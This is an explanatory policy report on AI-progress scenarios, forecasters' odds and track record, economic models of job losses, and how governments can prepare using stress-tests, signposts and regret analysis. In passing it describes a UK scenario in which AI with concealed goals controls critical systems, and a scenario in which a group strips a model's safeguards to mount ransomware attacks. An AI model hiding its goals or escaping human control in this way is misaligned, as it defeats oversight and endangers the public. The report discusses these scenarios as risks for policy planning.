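If AI doubled the pace of progress only once, the doubling time for software horizons would fall from seven months to three and a half and stay there. AI would reach every milestone sooner, but the line on the study's graphs would still be straight. This would be the Continues scenario at a higher speed. In the Accelerates scenario, each doubling has to take less time than the one before, so AI's contribution has to keep growing.

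The speedup from AI has to keep growing even to hold the faster pace, because ideas get harder to find. If each doubling takes 20% more research than the last, research effort must grow by 37% a year to sustain a doubling every seven months, and by 87% a year to sustain one every three and a half months. If new staff and chips supply growth of 37% a year, AI has to make research another 37% faster every year to keep progress from slowing again.

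Whether AI improves its own research fast enough to go beyond that is still open. Davidson divides the feedback into three links: better AI does more research work, more research work adds up to more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's result shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but shows less about the other two, and he concludes that "it could still go either way". Cotra is more alarmed because simply extrapolating a compounding speed-up leads to superintelligence within a year.

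Repeating METR's measurement, which gave a factor of 1.9, at regular intervals against the same baseline would settle the question. A factor that stayed near 2 would fit the Continues scenario, and one that kept rising without faster growth in compute or staff would fit Accelerates. The measurements would need to cover unreleased models at several companies, so that one firm catching up doesn't look like the whole field speeding up. They would also need harder tests, because models are nearing the maximum scores on current benchmarks. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations lasting access for such measurements.

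Precision matters as much as access. If the doubling time is now 3.6 months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the pace rises by half in one year and triples in two. METR's interval is so wide that a new estimate's interval would overlap it until the new estimate reached about 3.5. Because METR averages over about a year, that would not happen until around September 2028, when the doubling time would be six weeks.

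## Whether the scenarios should carry probabilities

Measurements may not show until 2028 whether AI progress is accelerating, and governments have to set budgets before then. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four scenarios because they consider the evidence too uncertain. The scenarios also don't cover every outcome. AI could, for example, advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. The probabilities therefore wouldn't add up to 100% unless Hobbs and colleagues redrew the scenarios or estimated how likely each was to come closest to the truth.

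### What the interviewed experts expected

The study still contains some information about likelihood. The experts' description of AI in 2030 fits the Slows and Continues scenarios. They expected the fastest gains in mathematics, programming and other structured reasoning, and in agents that do digital work. They expected slower gains in robotics, creativity, long-range planning and open-ended work with other people, and progress so far has largely followed that order.

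The experts probably thought Slows and Continues were the most likely scenarios, but their answers don't show by how much. Someone who gives Continues a 40% chance and Accelerates 35% might well describe the Continues scenario when asked what they expect, and so might someone who gives Accelerates 2%.

The interviewers asked the experts eight questions but never asked for a probability. The experts' estimates would have varied widely, because some considered even superintelligence plausible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people within decades. Estimates from the nine experts would have shown governments the extent of this disagreement, though they would not have settled how likely each scenario was.

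### The case for leaving odds out

Much of modern scenario planning comes from the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack led the work in the early 1970s. In his Harvard Business Review article *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), Wack argued that forecasts tend to fail when managers need them most, because they assume that tomorrow will resemble today. Shell's managers were used to cheap, plentiful oil. If Wack had asked them for odds before the 1973 oil shock, they would probably have assigned most of the probability to that continuing and planned for little else.

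Probabilities can also look more exact than they are. An insurer can estimate the odds of a house fire by counting past fires, but there is no comparable record for AI. Probabilities that add up to 100% across the scenarios also leave no room for developments nobody has thought of. The OECD's experts gave the possibility of such developments as one reason for their low confidence.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports sceptics' objection that a detailed scenario can be implausible even when each of its steps is plausible. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story is about 11% likely (0.8<sup>10</sup>). Probabilities therefore make sense only for broad classes of outcome, and Hobbs and colleagues describe their scenarios as classes of this kind.

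But people still judge how likely scenarios are when no numbers are given. Wack's team, for example, called one comfortable future the "three-miracle" scenario because it required three extremely unlikely things to happen at once. Wack also warned against sets of three scenarios that differ along a single dimension, because managers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. The OECD has four scenarios, but they differ mainly in the speed of progress, so many readers will probably still treat Slows or Continues as the forecast.

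Climate scientists have had the same dispute. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions without probabilities. The following year, Stephen Schneider of Stanford University objected in Nature that policymakers needed to know how likely severe warming was. He argued that if the experts didn't estimate this, people who knew less would. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, which don't have probabilities the way repeatable experiments do.

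Schneider's worry turned out to be justified. Many later studies treated RCP8.5, a very high emissions path, as the normal course of events. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this in Nature in 2020, and the IPCC acknowledged in its 2021 report that researchers considered such high emissions unlikely.

The reply to Schneider also applies to AI, because investors and governments can change how AI develops. Forecasters can partly address this problem by making their forecasts conditional, as Lifland and colleagues do when they assume no deliberate slowdown.

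### What a spending decision requires

Suppose a measure costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100 if AI progress accelerated. If the probability of that is p, the measure saves 100 × p on average, so it pays if

100 × p > 10, or p > 10%

A government that judges only by average costs acts as if the chance were above 10% when it buys the measure and below 10% when it declines. It doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 25% or 40%, because it would buy the measure either way. If the measure prevented only half the loss, the break-even chance would rise to 20%.

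Some decision rules don't use explicit probabilities but still need a rough judgement of them. One is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Buying the measure unnecessarily wastes 10, while failing to buy it when progress accelerates costs 90 more than buying it would have, so a government following this rule would buy. But it would also buy if the chance of the loss were one in a million, and if it followed the rule everywhere, it would run out of money. It has to exclude far-fetched cases first, which means judging roughly how probable they are. Hobbs and colleagues make such a judgement when they call all four scenarios plausible.

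A government can also reasonably pay more than the average saving to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they insure their homes. This lowers the break-even probability but doesn't remove it.

### Odds that others have published

*Preparing for the Age of AI*, a website that the Munich-based non-profit appliedAI Institute updated in August 2026, gives a 5% chance that AI progress will plateau over the next 36 months, a 50% chance that it will continue at its current pace and a 45% chance that it will accelerate. The institute avoids the OECD's problem with overlapping outcomes by asking which of the three scenarios will fit best.

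It then uses the odds to sort 33 policy measures. It considers 20 worthwhile whatever happens. Eight are tagged 95% because they are useful unless progress plateaus. The other five, including plans for sudden mass job losses, are tagged 45% because they are needed only if progress accelerates. To judge whether a measure tagged 45% is worth its cost, a government also needs estimates of that cost and of the loss the measure would prevent.

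*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the probabilities that survey respondents gave to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and its respondents included superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put the same scenarios to the members of its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The survey figures below are medians, so they may not add up to 100%.

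| Who gave the odds | Slowest course | Middle course | Fastest course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues: economists and AI experts | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Karger and colleagues: superforecasters | 41% | 46% | 10% |
| LEAP: experts | 24% | 50% | 20% |
| LEAP: superforecasters | 26% | 54% | 15% |
| appliedAI Institute | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The columns are hard to compare because they define their scenarios differently. In the surveys' "slow" scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. That is well beyond a plateau, so a 24% chance of slow progress is compatible with a 5% chance of a plateau. At the other end, "rapid" progress means that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, while the appliedAI Institute's accelerated pace allows for very powerful systems but requires only compounding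 gains. The OECD's Accelerates scenario requires less of robots than "rapid" does, so none of these figures can be applied to it directly.

The wording of the question matters too. An earlier LEAP report put the average expert's probability of rapid progress at 23%. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had actually asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. The institute corrected its report.

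Asking how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" would also give a different answer from asking how likely rapid progress is. In an example from titotal, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, but would choose "rapid" by mistake 20% of the time if progress were slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

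The institute defends asking about the panel because it can score the answers in 2030, even if people are still arguing about what counts as "rapid". Karger and colleagues also asked which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match, so their figures may be distorted in a similar way.

A later LEAP survey shows how much the answers depend on the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance by 2039, the same odds that LEAP's experts had given to rapid progress by 2030. That nine-year gap is large, even allowing for the survey's strict definition of AGI. AGI had to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical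 occupation, whereas "rapid" only has to be the closest of three descriptions.

For some decisions, the odds on AI progress also matter less than its effects. Karger and colleagues calculated that about 5% of the experts' uncertainty about American economic growth to 2030 came from not knowing whether AI progress would be rapid. Nearly all the rest was uncertainty about growth within each scenario, so a finance ministry would probably learn more from better research on AI's economic effects than from better odds. The same may not be true for a security agency worried about what hostile actors could do with AI.

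### How well forecasters have done

Probabilities are only as reliable as the forecasters who give them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked predictions about AI made in 2022 by 169 superforecasters and specialists. By mid-2025, AI had achieved four of the outcomes they were asked about. The superforecasters had given these outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. The superforecasters had given gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad a 2.3% chance.

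More recent forecasts also often underestimated the pace of progress. In the LEAP survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected AI's 80% time horizon for software to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

AI progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4% a year. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than a year after the report. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for a result of this kind. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance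 by the end of 2027.

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. But these misses are correlated. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so forecasts on many different tests were all too low, and a dozen such misses may reflect only one or two mistakes.

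Some forecasters have predicted AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's forecasts for five benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated progress on a programming benchmark and greatly underestimated it on a cybersecurity benchmark. The group was unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and they had to forecast only a year ahead. But those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no more accurately than those who expected them later.

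Forecasters don't underestimate progress in every technology. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Todd notes that most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment. Raising every forecast about AI by the same amount would therefore be a mistake.

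A plain projection of the existing trend did at least as well as individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. This supports the OECD's method of extending measured trends, but the choice of trend still matters, since the study's projection for software has proved too slow.

### Wide ranges after the misses

The record supports Hobbs and colleagues in one respect. The most accurate forecasters gave an outcome a 2.3% chance and it happened, so a government shouldn't ignore a scenario because someone rates it at a few per cent. Opinions also change quickly, so published odds need a date and regular revision. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* shows that in 2025 forecasters mostly moved their dates for AGI later, but everyone in the collection who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

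But forecasters mostly erred in the same direction, and treating all four scenarios alike doesn't account for this. AI has already passed its 2025 level in software and mathematics, so the scenario in which progress stalls at that level no longer deserves the same standing as the others.

A range wide enough to contain every outcome is never wrong but gives little guidance. A range with stated odds is more useful. For example, Cotra's January forecast of software time horizons put a 60% chance on a range of 15–40 hours, which allowed for the November result even though her central guess was too low. Over many such forecasts, anyone can check whether about 60% of the outcomes fall inside her ranges.

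Rough probability ranges would be enough for many government decisions. The published odds for the fastest course run from 10% to 45%. If a government uses that range for something like Accelerates, a measure that prevents a loss of 100 is worth buying at a cost of 5, whichever forecaster is right, but not at a cost of 50. At a cost of 30, the decision depends on which forecaster the government believes, so more accurate odds would be worth paying for. The appliedAI Institute puts the chance of a plateau at 5%. A measure that prevents the same loss from a plateau would not be worth buying at a cost of 10 given those odds, but it would be at a cost of 2, even if the true chance were only half as high.

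## How governments can prepare for all four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues advise governments to consider every plausible course for AI, but an education or finance ministry could hardly plan from their scenarios alone, because they describe what AI can do in 2030 but not how it affects jobs, security and economic growth. Other groups have worked out some of those effects, and planners have methods for choosing a policy without knowing which scenario will occur.

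### The same AI with different consequences

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives government departments scenarios to test their plans against. In its three capability trajectories, AI by 2030 outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most such tasks, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. These correspond fairly closely to Slows, Continues and Accelerates, perhaps partly because Hobbs was one of the outside reviewers. No trajectory corresponds to Stalls, because even in the slowest one, progress doesn't slow until after 2028.

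The Office combined capability with five other uncertainties and scored each from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

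A 5 for access means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and everyone can afford their models. A 5 for security means AI stays under human control and misuse is less frequent and less severe. A 5 for displacement means AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same level of AI. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, companies hand whole projects to AI, only half of the people it replaces find new work, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Even a government that was certain of the Continues scenario would therefore not know whether to expect a boom or mass unemployment.

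Five scenarios leave out many possible futures. For the first edition, officials combined two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. The 2026 edition has no scenario in which AI takes off and stays safe, and none in which AI is extremely capable but few organisations use it, although the Office considers the latter possible. A department with a lot at stake in either case has to write its own scenario.

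The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, also looks beyond capability in *The future of AI*. Its five scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research speeds up AI progress and whether one actor dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. In one ending of the Plateau scenario, AI shares crash but the technology stays useful and people have time to adapt. In the other, a late breakthrough spreads to a freely available model, a group removes the model's safeguards, and ransomware attacks overwhelm shops, logistics networks and local governments.

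Slower AI progress wouldn't be a reason for governments to spend less on security. In CFG's Plateau scenario, progress levels off by late 2026. That didn't happen, but the scenario's warning about security doesn't depend on the date. The UK's Open Frontier scenario similarly combines slower progress with frequent cyberattacks, because freely available models catch up with the frontier.

### From capability to wages and unemployment

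Neither set of scenarios calculates how AI's abilities turn into growth or job losses. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company, published a model that does this for the United States in September 2026. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, begin with tasks:

1. They multiply the share of human work that AI can affect by the share of that work for which people use it. In their extreme case, that is 50% × 60%, or 30% of all tasks.
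2. They assume a gain in productivity on each of those tasks, of about 35% in the modest case and 120% in the extreme one.
3. They divide the tasks into those that AI takes over and those in which it assists a worker. AI takes over half of them in the modest case and 90% in the extreme one.
4. Displaced workers look for other jobs, and the model calculates how long that takes and what happens to wages.

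The table gives the results for 2030. Knowledge workers are people in management, professional, sales and office jobs, who make up about 62% of employment.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Economic output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
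| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

These cases don't correspond one-to-one to the OECD's scenarios, because adoption matters as much as capability. If AI had the abilities of the extreme case but people used it as little as in the modest case, they would use it for only 10% of tasks (50% × 20%), less than in the substantial case. A scenario in which AI progress continues but adoption is slow could therefore look quite ordinary in the economic statistics.

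The losses could come mainly as unemployment or as lower pay, depending on how quickly wages adjust. The figure of 17.9% assumes that knowledge workers' wages close half the gap to their market level each year. If wages adjusted immediately, only 2.6% of knowledge workers would be unemployed, but their wages would be more than 42% lower than without AI. If wages hardly adjusted, 24% would be unemployed and the rest would earn slightly more than without AI. Better unemployment benefits alone would do little for people who kept their jobs at much lower pay.

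Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme case, a transfer of about 9% of economic output would keep knowledge workers' income where it would have been without AI. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark says that such growth would give governments options unimaginable today, and that policymakers "should get ready to spend". But almost all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital, so governments would have to tax capital to pay for the support. In the UK's Transformation Economy, most of the profits go abroad. A country in that position could lose jobs without collecting the tax revenue needed to support the workers affected.

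The model's figures are most useful for comparing assumptions. The model leaves out advanced robots, ordinary recessions, financial crashes and catastrophes. Its extreme case also makes several assumptions more severe at once, including the difficulty of changing occupation, so better AI explains only part of the difference between the columns. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some reviewers considered the extreme case a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understated effects already visible in the data.

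### Stress-testing a policy

To stress-test a policy, officials imagine it operating in each scenario and look for where it fails. The Government Office for Science tells departments to ask what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change today. Changes that help in several scenarios deserve priority.

Suppose a tax authority plans to close half of its telephone lines by 2029 because it expects AI to answer callers' questions. In Stalls, AI still makes false statements, so some callers pay the wrong tax. In Slows, AI handles routine questions, but people with complicated affairs still need to speak to staff. In Continues, the plan works until the AI supplier raises its prices or has an outage. In Accelerates, taxpayers' own AI agents send the authority huge numbers of queries and appeals.

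The authority could respond by closing lines only once the AI's error rate falls below a set level, and by keeping enough trained staff to take over. The error-rate rule prevents the failure in the Stalls scenario, and the trained staff help in the other three. The test didn't require anyone to decide which scenario was most likely.

The Office recommends two further exercises. In one, officials add a shock, such as a leading developer pulling so far ahead that its rivals never catch up. In the other, called backcasting, they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. Stress-testing can make a government treat the future as something it can only react to, and backcasting corrects this.

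Testing plans against only some scenarios can miss important risks, as an analysis by the UK's health department shows. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable and chose the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. This saved effort, and the department reasonably wanted to know how the health service would cope with powerful AI. But a hospital plan that relies on AI diagnosis is most likely to fail if AI disappoints or doctors refuse to use it. All three scenarios score at least 3 for capability and 4 for adoption, so they are poor tests of either risk.

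### Measures for every scenario, and options for some

Some measures are useful in all four scenarios. Better cyber defences are a good candidate, since malicious use of AI persists in all five of the UK's scenarios. Regular statistics on how organisations use AI are another, because every later decision will depend on them. AI News' *Anthropic shares policy ideas to prepare for AI driven economic shifts* lists ideas for nearly all outcomes, including grants for trainee positions and structured training.

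A measure can seem useful in all four scenarios simply because it is vague. "Invest in skills" is an example, since the value of training depends on which skills it teaches. A course in writing prompts for today's models might be worthless if AI progress accelerates but useful for years if it stalls. Officials also have to compare the benefit with the cost in each scenario, because a measure that helps a little in all of them may still be a waste of money.

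For measures that only some scenarios require, a government can prepare now, at a small cost, so that it can act quickly later. It could pass a law on income support for displaced workers, build the payment system and test it on a few thousand people, without starting the full scheme. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the difference between the cases appears after 2027. A government that noticed the difference in 2028 and then needed two years to build a payment system would not finish until 2030, when unemployment in the extreme case is 11.9%. If the system were already built, the government might need only two months to start the full scheme.

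Options also cost money to maintain. Software ages, trained staff leave and laws go out of date, so a payment system that nobody has tested for three years may not work. A ministry should include upkeep in the cost of each option and drop those that are no longer likely to be useful.

### Signposts that trigger action

A signpost is an observable event or measurement, chosen in advance, that shows which scenario is coming about. It is much more useful if the government also decides how it will respond and who is responsible. The examples below use measurements that METR and statistical offices make or could make, and the thresholds are illustrations.

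| Signpost | What it suggests | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The longest software time horizon doesn't grow for 12 months | A plateau, though above the 2025 level | Postpone power lines for data centres that nobody has started to build |
| The doubling time rises from 3.6 months to over seven and stays there for 15 months | A marked slowdown | Keep more staff to review AI's work |
| METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic rises from 1.9 to over 3.5 | Accelerates | Bring forward rules for automated AI research |
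| Unemployment rises by 1.5 percentage points among knowledge workers but falls elsewhere | AI is displacing workers, whichever scenario is under way | Start the income support scheme |

The waiting times follow from the measurements' margins of error. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 to seven months, it would take almost 15 months for time horizons to be only a quarter as long as under the old trend. Because METR's intervals are wide, a smaller gap could be due to chance.

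Economic signposts are easier to misread. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists say that the next year or two could show which path is unfolding, but that other economic shocks could obscure the early signs. A rise in total unemployment might just reflect a recession, which usually raises unemployment in most occupations. In Anthropic's model, by contrast, AI raises unemployment among knowledge workers and lowers it elsewhere. The gap between the two groups is therefore a better signpost than the total, though an imperfect one, because a crash in technology shares could also hit office jobs hardest.

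Unemployment is also a late signal, so governments need an earlier one, such as the share of tasks for which companies use AI, for responses that take two years to prepare. For quick responses, they can wait for the unemployment figures. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* links measures to the severity of job losses. At 10% unemployment, the priority would be expanding unemployment insurance. At unprecedented levels, governments would need new taxes and longer-lasting income for much of the workforce.

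Legislators can make the response automatic. Under the American Extended Benefits programme, unemployed people can receive extra weeks of payments once unemployment in their state passes thresholds set in law. An automatic response prevents a government from ignoring an inconvenient signpost, but a badly chosen threshold costs money until the legislature changes it.

### Reducing vulnerability when nobody knows the odds

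For some dangers, nobody can say in advance how likely the harm is, how bad it would be or which measurement would give warning. In such cases, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) suggest that governments reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and preserve the capacity to adapt. Their article, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, appears on OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy website. The approach comes from a short guide that three researchers developed with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

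A hospital worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks could prepare without estimating how many will occur. It could reduce its vulnerability by repairing software flaws quickly. It could limit the spread of harm by separating its networks, so that an intruder in the billing system can't reach the ventilators. It could preserve its capacity to adapt by keeping paper procedures and staff who can work without AI.

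A formula from security planning shows why this works. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) analyses risk through threat, vulnerability and consequence, which planners often multiply:

expected loss = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × damage if it does

If better defences halve an attack's chance of success, they halve the hospital's expected loss, whether it faces one attack a year or a hundred. The hospital still needs a rough idea of the threat to decide how much to spend, since halving a tiny loss isn't worth much. One way to get it is to price hypothetical disasters. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the American government has long required insurers to do this for terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

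The approach already has some political support. Ahmed reported in September that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had called on countries to strengthen their defences (*U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*, 2026). But resilience works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from. In the UK's Take-Off scenario, AI with concealed goals controls critical systems, and separate hospital networks would be little help. Governments would have to prevent that outcome, which means acting before anyone can measure how likely it is.

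### Choosing between three retraining policies

Planners can choose between policies without estimating how likely each scenario is. They can work out each policy's regret in each scenario, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that scenario, and then pick the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a government has three ways to retrain office workers whose jobs AI may take over:

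- **Wait:** keep the existing courses and respond to job losses when they happen.
- **Expandable:** start a small scheme now, with agreements that let colleges take ten times as many people at short notice.
- **Large:** retrain a large number of office workers now for jobs that AI affects less.

The table shows each policy's total cost in billions, including the courses and the income that displaced workers lose. The regret is in brackets. All the costs are invented.

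| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 (0) | 6 (0) | 20 (9) | 50 (22) | 22 |
| Expandable | 5 (3) | 7 (1) | 14 (3) | 32 (4) | 4 |
| Large | 15 (13) | 13 (7) | 11 (0) | 28 (0) | 13 |

In the Accelerates scenario, for instance, the large programme is the cheapest policy, at 28. Waiting costs 50, so its regret is 22. In the Stalls scenario, waiting is cheapest, and the large programme wastes 13 on people who didn't need to change jobs.

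The rule selects the expandable scheme because it costs at most 4 more than the cheapest policy in each of the four scenarios. It is never the cheapest itself, so a government that planned for only one scenario would not choose it.

The result depends on the scheme being able to expand quickly. If colleges couldn't find teachers fast enough and the scheme's cost in the Accelerates scenario rose from 32 to 42, its largest regret would be 14, while the large programme's would be 13, making the large programme the better choice. Officials would learn more by testing how fast colleges can expand than by refining the other eleven numbers.

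A known flaw of the regret rule is that adding a policy nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose officials add a permanent income for all office workers, costing 40, 35, 15 and 10 in the four scenarios. Its largest regret is 38, so officials using the rule would reject it. But it lowers the best possible cost in Accelerates from 28 to 10, which raises the expandable scheme's largest regret to 22 and the large programme's to 18. Officials would then choose the large programme. They should therefore list every serious option before calculating, and distrust a choice that changes when they add another option.

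The policy with the lowest average cost can differ from the one with the smallest possible regret. With the appliedAI Institute's odds of 5% for a plateau, 50% for continued progress and 45% for acceleration, the large programme would cost 18.9 on average and the expandable one 21.7. A government confident in those odds might choose the large programme for its lower average cost, despite the larger possible regret. Since job losses depend on adoption as well as capability, a real analysis would need at least two versions of each scenario, with different levels of adoption.

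### The risk of spreading effort too thin

Critics can object that a government that prepares for all four scenarios won't prepare properly for any of them. A department that tests 20 policies against four scenarios has 80 tests to run, or 160 if it considers fast and slow adoption separately. Each option costs money to maintain, and the officials who write scenarios could be repairing old computer systems instead. Scenarios can also become an excuse for delay, because a minister can always say that it is too early to know which one is coming.

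Preparing for all four scenarios can spread effort thin, which is a good reason not to treat all scenarios and policies alike. Most policies are easy to reverse and don't need scenario analysis. Governments should save the full analysis for decisions that are expensive, slow to take effect or hard to undo, such as those about power lines, pensions and the training of doctors. Even for these, a department can drop scenarios that the evidence has ruled out, and many preparations for the remaining ones overlap. For example, the same cyber defences help protect a hospital whether AI progress slows or accelerates.

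Delay is the more serious danger. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé describe a dilemma in which governments can either act on limited evidence or wait for conclusive evidence that may come too late to prevent harm. A deadline can resolve this dilemma, though a list of scenarios alone doesn't. If an income support scheme takes two years to build and the government wants it ready by the start of 2030, work has to begin by the end of 2027. The government can announce now that it will start then unless specified signposts show that the scheme is unnecessary. If the evidence is unclear, the work goes ahead, and a minister who wants to wait has to give a reason.
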